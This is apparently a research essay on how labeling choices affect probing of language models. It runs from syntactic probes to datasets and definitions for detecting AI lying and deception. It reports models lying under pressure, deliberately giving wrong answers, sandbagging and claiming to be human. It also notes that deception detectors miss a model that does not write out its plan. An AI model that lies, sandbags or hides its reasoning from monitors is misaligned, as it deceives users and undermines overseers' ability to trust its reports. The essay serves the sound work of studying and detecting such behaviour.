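SAEs that differ only in their starting point share the same assumptions, so they can agree for that reason. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that some designs are built to find concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK designs can handle some other arrangements, but they assume that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Real models seem to break both assumptions. They can represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, for example, while truth may need only one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that a concept is a direction, and describes an alternative in which concepts are points.

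### Do human and model concepts converge?

The choice of labels would matter less if people and capable models tended to arrive at the same concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what they are converging to.

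Gröger and colleagues' reply, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), argues for a narrower claim. Similarity scores can rise with model size, or with the number of layers compared, without any real convergence. After the team corrected for this, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. Models still increasingly agreed on which items were near neighbors, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handled the best match across layers. They consider the question open.

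Even if models agreed on near neighbors, that would not show which labels are right, because a labeler could still group the same clusters in many ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because the models may share only a statistical model of the data.

The evidence about people is less direct. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention the connection to brains only in passing, and tests it separately. Even a close match with brain activity would not settle the choice of annotation scheme, since people with the same kind of brain designed both UD and SUD.

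Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that existing human vocabulary is inadequate for understanding AI. The clustering results partly support this. Most of BERT's clusters matched no single part of speech, and Sajjad and colleagues found clusters that combined several properties and that existing categories didn't describe well. But Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could make sense of 87% of the clusters they saw, so the results are better evidence of limits in annotation schemes than of limits in human language. For example, no standard tag means "decimal number used in a percentage", but the phrase is ordinary English.

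The other 13% might include concepts that people have no words for, or they might be accidents of the clustering. Repeating the analysis with different words and a different number of clusters would help tell these apart, because an accidental group is less likely to reappear.

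## Distinctions the labels leave out, and whether the model uses them

A probe can also reveal distinctions missing from its labels. To look for them, researchers pick sentences with the same label and check whether the probe's outputs differ.

### "Seemed to" and "wanted to"

*Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compares sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". Their dependency trees are identical, but generative syntax, the tradition that grew out of Noam Chomsky's work, gives them different structures. In this analysis, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", with an extra layer of structure between "they" and the words after the verb.

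Kennedy ran 33,120 such sentences through eight models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured distances with structural probes, which researchers train to reproduce distances in dependency trees. The averages were:

| Pair of words | Links in the dependency tree | Probe distance, "wanted" type | Probe distance, "seemed" type |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
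| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A probe that had learned the dependency distances perfectly would give both types of sentence the same distances, so the differences in the first three rows can't come from the labels. These differences go in the direction generative syntax predicts, and "annoy" and "him", which the extra layer doesn't separate, are equally far apart in both types.

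But every probe makes errors, and anything in the activations that affects those errors could produce a difference like this. Kennedy accepts that the difference could come from meaning. In one sentence "they" are the people who want something, while in the other "seemed" gives them no such role. The results for "to" also fit the structural explanation poorly. The extra layer sits above "to" as well, yet when Kennedy analyzed the models separately, "to" showed a significant difference in only two of the eight.

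### A sign reversal in 13 models

Chen and Chin took the method further in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained structural probes on UD's English Web Treebank for 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions:

- "What did she see him eat?" (bare)
- "What did she expect him to eat?" (infinitival)
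- "What did she think he ate?" (finite)

In their analysis, UD puts one link between the lower subject ("him" or "he") and the lower verb ("eat" or "ate") in all three questions. But in every model, at a majority of layers, the probes placed the two words closer together in the finite question than in the bare one, and farther apart in the infinitival one. The typical change ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite questions and from +0.08 to +0.31 for infinitival ones, on a baseline of about 2 to 3.

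Simple explanations don't easily account for a change of sign. The "to" between "him" and "eat" could explain the longer infinitival distance, but word separation doesn't explain the shorter distance in the finite question, since the words are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat". Nor would the finite distance be shorter if more structure always meant more distance, because the finite question has the most structure of the three.

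Chen and Chin use phase theory, a part of Chomsky's Minimalist Program. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases, and once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its outer edge. A full clause is a phase, and so is the part of a clause that contains a transitive verb and its object. In "him to eat", a phase boundary falls between "him" and "eat". "He ate" has the same boundary, but both words are also inside a larger phase, the full clause. Chen and Chin adopt an analysis in which "him eat" has no phase of its own.

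The theory describes how a grammar builds sentences and makes no predictions about vectors, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar activations. The boundary then increases the distance between "he" and "ate", while the shared clause reduces it. The theory doesn't fix the strength of either effect, so the account could have explained a finite distance above or below the bare one. It does predict a shorter distance in the finite question than in the infinitival one. Chen and Chin call their explanation "one possible account" and treat the sign reversal as the main finding.

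They also measured the distance from "what" to the lower subject. "What" starts as the object of "eat" and moves to the front, crossing one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival and three in the finite. The distance was longest in the finite question in all 13 models. The difference between the bare and infinitival questions was weaker, and three models did not clearly show it.

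### What UD does with "expect"

The argument holds only if UD's distances stay the same, and UD's own guidelines suggest that they don't. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, a guideline page on clauses that lack their own subject, uses the example "We expect them to change their minds". Although "them" is the understood subject of "change", the page makes it the object of "expect", so the path from "them" to "change" runs through "expect" and has two links. In "He ate", the path from subject to verb has one link.

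The bare questions, which use the verbs "see", "watch", "make" and "let", may also have two links. In *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, a post on an issue tracker for the treebank that Chen and Chin used, tzshi (2018) counted 903 places where a verb has both an object and a clause of this kind. Another contributor looked at some of them and found "make" and "let" among the verbs.

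| Question | Words from lower subject to lower verb | Links, as Chen and Chin count them | Links under UD's rule | Probe distance relative to bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 1 | 1 | 2 with "make" or "let" | baseline |
| expect him to eat | 2 | 1 | 2 | longer |
| think he ate | 1 | 1 | 1 | shorter |

If UD's rule gives the right count, the reversal can be explained without phases. The finite distance is shorter because UD has fewer links there, and the infinitival distance is longer because of "to".

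Chen and Chin mention the rival analysis of "him" in a footnote and say that their design requires only a constant distance. They checked this with an automatic parser, which found the same distance in all three questions for 98.8% of the sets. But the parser follows its own scheme. They argue that this scheme agrees with UD on the links that matter here, but the guideline's example with "expect" suggests otherwise. UD's distances are the relevant ones because the probes learned from UD's trees.

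A control experiment by Chen and Chin does not settle the question. It kept the higher verb fixed, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival distance was longer in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39, so the difference does not depend on using verbs of thinking in one question and verbs of wanting in the other. However, UD's rule and word distance both predict this ordering, because the infinitival question has the extra word "to". Word distance could not explain the earlier reversal, in which the finite distance was shorter than the bare one. But in the control experiment, the finite distance was slightly longer than the bare one in four models.

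UD's rule does not explain the result for "what". It puts three links between "what" and "him" in the infinitival question and two between "what" and "he" in the finite one, so the finite distance should have been shorter. A probe error might explain the result. Because these models read left to right, the activation of "what", the first word, is the same in all three questions and contains no information about which verb it belongs to. If the probe attaches "what" to the higher verb, as in "What did she think?", the path from "what" to "he" runs through "think" and "ate" and has three links, while the path to "him" runs only through "expect" and has two. Checking which verb the probes attach "what" to would show whether this happens.

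On this reading, both sets of results come from a distinction UD's labels already make, between a noun phrase that is the object of the preceding verb and one that begins a new clause.

### Patching the verb

Chen and Chin's strongest evidence comes from activation patching, which means replacing an activation with one from another input and measuring what changes. While a model processed "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced the activation of "expect" at an early layer with the activation of "think" from a matching finite question. They left the text unchanged, including "him" and "to", and measured the probe distances at later layers.

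If later layers use the verb's activation to predict what kind of clause follows, swapping in the activation from "think" should move "him" away from "what" and toward "eat". The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. In three more, both distances changed as predicted in only one direction of the swap. In the remaining two, the distance from "what" changed the wrong way in both directions.

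The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, but replacing a verb with another of the same type never changed a distance by more than 0.17. These figures are the largest significant changes among up to three neighboring layers, so an average would be smaller.

Patching leaves the words unchanged, so unlike a comparison of different sentences, it rules out the length of the clause and the presence of "to" as causes of the effect. But the activations of "think" and "expect" differ in many ways, including whether the next noun phrase is likely to be the verb's object. If the probe tracks only that difference, swapping the activations should still move the distances in the predicted directions.

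Relabeling the training data would be a good way to separate the two explanations. A researcher could attach "them" to "change" instead of "expect" throughout the treebank, do the same after "make" and "let", and train new probes on the same activations. If the finite distance were no longer shorter than the bare one, the original effect came from UD's labels. If it were still shorter, phase theory or something like it would have much better support.

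Patching also doesn't show whether any of this affects what the model writes, because the measured effect is a change in later activations, as read by a probe. Chen and Chin say it is a separate question whether the model's behavior relies on the structure.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical judgments

Researchers who use probes find grammatical information almost wherever they look for it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, analyzed 147 studies that used probes and found similar success rates across areas of syntax. If models rely on the structures that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate probes to follow grammatical rules better.

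In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe on UD trees. Two predicted distances between words, and the third predicted each word's head. They measured grammatical behavior with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

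The team then fitted a line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (attachment score)

For the standard structural probe, β₁ was 0.133. A model whose probe recovered ten more links in every hundred would therefore get about 1.3 more pairs right in every hundred. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. For the probe that predicted heads, β₁ was zero. A sample of 32 models is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles these sentences.

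Only one of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, the choice between words such as "himself" and "themselves", showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that it means much, because a control probe predicted how well models handled irregular word forms about as strongly. They had trained that probe to predict how similar two words are in a set of word vectors that ignore context, a task that doesn't require sentence structure.

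An overall attachment score includes many links that don't matter to a particular rule, so the team also looked at single links. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", a model has to connect the verb with "prints" and not with "vase". For most models, in three of the four difficult sets the team examined, the probe got the crucial link right and the model got the pair wrong, or vice versa, in 40% to 60% of cases, which is about as often as two unrelated coin flips disagree.

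The choice of UD limited this test. In a sentence with "have alarmed", "have" agrees with the subject, but UD links the subject to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues had to drop such sentences, and in the two agreement sets only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs were usable. SUD links the subject to the auxiliary, so a probe trained on SUD could have covered them. A left-to-right model could not use UD's link to predict "has" or "have" anyway, because "alarmed" comes after the auxiliary.

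*Derivational Probing* (2025) traced how BERT builds structure from small phrases in its lower layers to whole clauses in higher ones. The paper reports that the timing of the larger structures was critical for subject-verb agreement, so the layer where a structure appears may be more informative than a single score for the best layer. Information can also be present without showing up in a model's preferences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammaticality generally did worse than comparing the model's probabilities, but on some BLiMP sets they did better in nearly every model.

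### Removing a property

Comparing models can show that probe accuracy and behavior aren't correlated, but not whether a particular model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing properties from BERT's activations.

They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last layer. Then they removed the direction it relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

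h′ = h − (w·h)w

and w·h′ is always 0, so the probe has nothing left to go on. Another probe may still find the property along another direction. The team therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they let BERT predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

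BERT named about 94% of the words correctly at the start, which is high because the words themselves were in the input. Its activations have 768 dimensions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
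| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt those predictions far more than removing random directions did, so they depended on something in the part-of-speech directions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, though six is a small number for a correlation.

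The result for dependency links is much less informative than its low score suggests. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. When BERT had to guess each word from context with the word itself hidden, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy.

"Unused" also refers only to what happens after the last layer in this experiment, when all that remains is to choose a word. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When Elazar and colleagues removed the boundaries from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the damage to BERT's predictions was greatest around layers 5 to 7.

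### When rival schemes pass the same test

Removing parts of speech hurt BERT's accuracy much more on some kinds of words than on others. With the word hidden, removing the 12 tags cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "a" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In many of the errors, BERT predicted a content word in place of a function word, such as "rotate" for "and" or "say" for "of".

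BERT therefore seems to need the distinction between function words and content words, which nearly every tag set makes in some form. The experiment is much weaker evidence that it needs these particular 12 tags, because the 45-tag scheme passed the same test on the same activations. Removing the 45-tag distinctions did more damage, but it also took out more than twice as many directions, and Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties when the amounts removed differ so much.

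Two labeling schemes can both pass a test that removes a probe's direction and checks whether the output changes, even if the model uses neither direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model's output equals the first one. A probe for scheme A finds the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a probe for scheme B finds (0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity between them is only 0.28. For the activation (1, 0), the output is 1. Removing A's direction leaves (0.36, −0.48), and removing B's leaves (0.36, 0.48), so the output drops to 0.36 in both cases.

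Removing one scheme's direction and then the other's doesn't show which scheme the model uses. After B's direction is removed, removing what is left of A's lowers the output from 0.36 to 0, so A seems to contribute something that B lacks. Removing them in the reverse order makes B look equally necessary. Interventions on directions for harmfulness have the same problem.

To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully with the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% with dependency links, so removing the links had also removed other information. They acknowledge that even full recovery doesn't prove that only the label information was removed, because the model may use the restored labels to make up for other lost information.

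Results can also depend on the probe that supplies the directions. Agarwal and colleagues report that when Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) changed activations to remove what a probe had found, the models' behavior changed in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

A causal test can still rule out a scheme. If removing the scheme's distinction completely, at every layer, changes nothing, the model probably doesn't need that distinction for the task. Crediting an effect to one scheme would require removing its distinction while leaving the rival scheme's intact, which may be impossible. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model may not represent a property such as part of speech separately from other properties of the text.

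## What counts as honest or deceptive in probe datasets

Switching from UD to SUD changes which words a label links, but the label still describes the sentence. Datasets of honest and deceptive text differ in what the label describes. Depending on the dataset, "dishonest" may describe the sentence, the prompt that came before it, or a mismatch between the sentence and what the model says at other times.

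### Four labeling rules

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, labeled sentences by whether they were factually true. They made most of their 6,084 sentences from reference tables and created false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, one false sentence gave hydrogen an atomic number of 34. For general science, they had ChatGPT write facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 statements that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

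Despite the paper's title, these labels don't depend on what the model believes. Azaria and Mitchell wanted facts that would have appeared in the model's training data, but its answers gave little evidence that it had learned them. When they asked it directly whether the statements were true, without giving examples first, its accuracy never rose above 52%.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) reuses the true sentences from this dataset but labels each one by the instruction before it, which tells the model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adopted these instruction pairs for their 2025 deception probes. *Representation Engineering* defines an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. By that definition, a model that asserts "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is presumably being honest under either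 instruction, but the dataset labels the sentence dishonest when the instruction is to pretend to be dishonest.

The detector built from these pairs responded to more than lies. In one example, a model honestly reported a grade of D-minus, then added that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better", and the detector flagged that phrase.

The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*, compares a model's answers with each other. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts two more questions approach it indirectly. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. The answer under pressure is its statement, S, and the reply is a lie if

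S ≠ B

This test doesn't use the actual facts. If the model's neutral answers conflict, it has no belief to contradict, so its reply doesn't count as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies either. These cases are common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's results were evasions, refusals or cases without a consistent belief. Anyone who trains a probe on such replies has to decide whether to label them honest or leave them out.

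Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, also compares statements with beliefs. Moustafa and colleagues describe one part in which models learned a user's gender through training and were told to keep it secret. A reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing the gender but parallel tests show that it does. In another part, models are told to convince the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human.

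Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count a response in their DolusChat dataset as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. They used language models to write about 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. But their instructions to the models asked for a wider range of deceptive replies, which could omit, fabricate, exaggerate or minimize. In a sample scenario from those instructions, a commander has missed the deadline for a required safety course and asks whether there is anything important to know. The "deceptive" reply gives the "main updates" as bus maintenance and good passenger feedback. This reply hides the missed deadline, but the context doesn't directly contradict anything in it, except perhaps the word "main".

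### Five responses under each rule

The labels in this table come from applying the rules to five illustrative responses, not from the datasets. "Silent" means the rule gives no label. The model's beliefs are correct except in the first row, and the context contains relevant facts only in the second and fourth rows.

| Response | Factual truth | Instruction | Elicited belief | DolusChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
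| **Sincere error.** The model answers that the Great Wall was mainly symbolic, as it does whenever anyone asks. | False | Silent | Honest | Not deceptive |
| **Misleading truth.** Asked about problems, the model mentions only good news, all of it true. | True | Silent | Not a lie | Deceptive by the writing instructions, but not by the definition |
| **Requested fiction.** In a story that the user asked for, the Moon is made of cheese. | False | Silent | A lie by the formula, but MASK leaves out such prompts | Not deceptive |
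| **Denial of a secret.** The prompt gives the user's gender and asks for secrecy, and the model denies knowing it. | False | Silent | Lie | Deceptive |
| **True sentence under a dishonest prompt.** Told to pretend to be dishonest, the model gives a true fact about Aruba. | True | Dishonest | Honest | Not deceptive |

If "false" counts as dishonest and "true" as honest, the denial is the only response on which no two rules conflict. This agreement depends on whether the secret is in the context. In Liars' Bench, the model learns the user's gender through training. If the prompt doesn't repeat it, nothing in the context contradicts the denial, and DolusChat's definition doesn't apply.

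A probe can therefore learn one labeling rule perfectly and still score poorly on a dataset labeled by another. A perfect probe for factual truth would flag the sincere error and the story but not the misleading truth.

Misleading truths are a problem for any rule based only on what the model asserts. Researchers at Anthropic point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. But omissions are hard to label, because someone has to decide what the reply should have included, so Moustafa and colleagues began with only fabrications and added omissions and exaggerations later.

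### Does lying require an intent to deceive?

Philosophers disagree about what a lie is, too. Ren and colleagues follow a definition from James Mahon's encyclopedia article on lying and deception, in which a speaker lies by making a statement they believe to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. A sincere error isn't a lie because the speaker believes it, and a novel isn't a lie because the novelist doesn't intend readers to believe the story. Someone who misleads with a true statement is trying to deceive but isn't lying.

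Thomas Carson challenged the second condition in 2006. In one of his examples, a student caught cheating tells the dean, "I did not cheat." The student knows that the dean won't believe this but never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. The student has no hope of deceiving the dean but still seems to be lying. Philosophers call such statements bald-faced lies. Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that these are not lies, or that the speaker means to deceive somebody.

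If lying doesn't require an intent to deceive, something else has to separate it from fiction. Carson argues that liars warrant the truth of what they say, which is roughly a promise that it is true, and novelists don't. Carson also requires the statement to be false, whereas Mahon's definition requires only that the speaker believe it is false.

Definitions of lying for language models also differ on whether to include intent. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, in *How to catch an AI liar*, define lying as outputting a false statement despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense, and don't mention intent. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition but don't test for it in each reply. Instead, they wrote scenarios in which someone could plausibly use the model's answer to mislead people.

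This difference affects real labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) tested Gemma 3 27B on an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset. In each prompt, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, adds that the right answer would help them build a weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

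If Gemma knew the right answer, this counts as a lie under the belief rule. It probably isn't one under the traditional definition, because Gemma immediately revealed what it was doing. Smith and colleagues think the model may have wanted to refuse and given a wrong letter as a compromise with the instruction, or it may have meant to deceive the user but failed to hold back its usual disclaimer.

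### What does a model believe?

Any rule based on belief requires a way to tell what a model believes. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model knows well. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true. It should work the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

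Probes can fail the coherence requirement. Natarajan and colleagues report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, the probes misclassified negated versions of sentences from their own training data. A probe that detects belief and scores "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" as true should score "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" as false. The failure doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about Oranjestad, because the probe may have learned another feature that separated the true training sentences from the false ones.

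MASK tests coherence through the model's answers, which avoids relying on a probe but assumes that a belief expressed under neutral questioning persists when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues found cases where this assumption looks doubtful. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere error and not a lie.

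Role-play raises the opposite problem. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility that has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, beginning "I snap to attention", and assured the President that all was well. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. Once it was free to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

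The belief rule compares the reply with an answer from another context, so it finds a contradiction whether the model has changed its mind, is playing a part or is lying.

Ren and colleagues checked their labels by telling GPT-4o to step out of its role and asking whether its last answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they compared. This is good evidence that the model could tell which statements were false, but weaker evidence that it was lying, because an actor would also admit afterward that a line in a play was untrue.

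Asking a model the same question in different ways is a reasonable test of what it believes when it has no reason to hide anything. But a model that is keeping up a lie may give the same false answer every time, so the test is least reliable in the cases that matter most for detecting deception.

### What does a model intend?

Intent is harder still. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast this with simpler behavior that also misleads. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without having any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think.

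Researchers can help distinguish deception from a learned habit by checking whether the behavior changes when the listener's beliefs change. If a dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the dog has probably just learned a habit. Similar tests work on models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and suspect that it has only learned a response to the name. If the model kept giving wrong answers to an Alice who had just stated the right answer, that would support their suspicion.

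Datasets rarely test how the same model behaves in other conversations, and a single transcript doesn't show whether a reply is honest or deceptive. Two identical replies could need different labels because the models that wrote them would have behaved differently in another conversation.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labelers can use this as evidence. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But a dataset that relies on written plans will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write its plan down. A probe trained on it could also learn to recognize the wording of the plans, and testing on the same dataset wouldn't expose this, because every example labeled deceptive would contain such wording.

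Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie and checked each model's written reasoning for evidence that it believed the opposite of what it said. According to a post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, most earlier models trained to lie failed this kind of check. If those models didn't believe the opposite of what they said, a detector that missed their "lies" may have been working correctly, and one that caught them may have been detecting something other than lying.

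### The human simulator

Even a probe that matches its labels perfectly may have learned to predict the labeler's judgments instead of the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and make the camera's picture look normal. The system's internal state might still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using that internal state. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

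Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reports the information stored inside the system, while a human simulator reports what a person looking at the camera would conclude. They give the same answers unless the evidence would fool a person.

Testing rival schemes on the examples where they disagree is much harder here than in syntax, because the labeler gets the disputed examples wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and the evidence misleads them in 20. Against their labels, a perfect direct translator scores 98% and a perfect human simulator scores 100%. Choosing the higher-scoring reporter therefore means choosing the simulator, and held-out examples don't help if the same people labeled them.

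A language model learns to predict human writing, which requires information about what people think. If its activations contain something like "most people would agree with this", a linear probe could read that instead of truth, even though the probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself.

Azaria and Mitchell's results fit this possibility. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences and asked three people to check them. The people labeled 48.6% of the sentences true, while the probe classified about 70% as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe may classify any sentence that seems plausible as true. The human labels also had problems. All three people rejected the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter.

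*Representation Engineering* provides some evidence on the other side. It tested directions for truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the largest LLaMA 2 chat model, the best direction picked the right answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the standard method of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A direction for popular opinion should do badly on these questions, but one for what a well-informed labeler would say could do as well as one for truth, because well-informed people wrote the answer key.

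### Relabeling the same replies

The human simulator is not much of a problem for a UD probe. UD is a set of conventions, so a probe that always predicts what a careful UD annotator would write is working as intended. The labels were not designed to show whether the model itself uses UD's links.

Deception labels are meant to describe something beyond the labeler's conventions, so researchers have more ways to check them than they have for syntax labels. They can ask the model the same question without pressure, tell it to stop role-playing, or change what the listener already knows. No similar test of a model would show whether "from" or "room" is the head of "from the room".

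Researchers rarely label the same replies under different definitions of deception. Moustafa and colleagues, for instance, compared fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but used a different set of replies for each.

MASK already contains most of what a cleaner comparison needs. For each reply, it records the model's statement S, its belief B and the true answer T. A researcher could label the same replies in two ways:

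false if S ≠ T

lie if S ≠ B

For yes-or-no facts, the two labels agree when the model's belief is correct and disagree when it is wrong. Suppose a model believes that the Great Wall was mainly symbolic, but pressure from the prompt leads it to say the wall was mainly for defense. That answer is a lie under MASK's rule but not under Carson's definition, because it is true.

If a model has a consistent belief about 1,000 such facts and is right about 800, the two rules label the other 200 replies differently. The researcher could train one probe on each set of labels and compare the probes on these 200 replies. The researcher could also train a single probe on the 800 replies where the labels match, then check which rule's labels it matches on the other 200.

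The result could still be confounded, because models are more likely to be wrong about obscure facts. The 200 disputed replies would therefore differ from the rest in subject and probably in the model's confidence. Comparing them with replies about equally obscure facts that the model gets right would help show whether the probe was tracking truth, belief or only confidence.

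## Deception probes tested on kinds of deception they were not trained on

If a probe has found a model's own distinction between honesty and deception, it should still work on new forms of deception. Researchers test this by training probes on one dataset and scoring them on others. Most probes do much worse on the new data, and some rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

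In Natarajan and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of honest and dishonest instructions affected a probe's performance far more than the choice of facts did. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0% of the variation, almost the same share as on Gemma, and the facts for 4.5%.

The team then checked whether different kinds of deception need different instructions. They took sixteen kinds from a taxonomy in a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork: white lies, exaggeration, evasion, bluffs, concealment, pretense, tricks, impersonation, counterfeits, forgery, dishonesty under pressure, backstabbing, false alarms, hoaxes, partial truths and overt lies. A language model wrote a pair of instructions for each, one honest and one dishonest. For concealment, the dishonest instruction was to hide how one knows things or leave out relevant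 context, and the honest one was to be open about the basis for one's claims. Another 34 pairs phrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

The test consisted of ten datasets of replies that Gemma wrote itself, including parts of MASK and Liars' Bench. The mean AUROC was 0.689 with the standard pair of instructions and 0.721 with the single pair that did best on a small validation set. It rose to 0.797 when the team picked the best taxonomy pair separately for each dataset. The gains varied widely:

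| Dataset | Standard pair | Best taxonomy pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on lies about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the team chose each winner using the same labels that they then scored it on. Some winners will have been lucky. One of the datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, and at that size the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

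√((27 + 27 + 1) / (12 × 27 × 27)) ≈ 0.08

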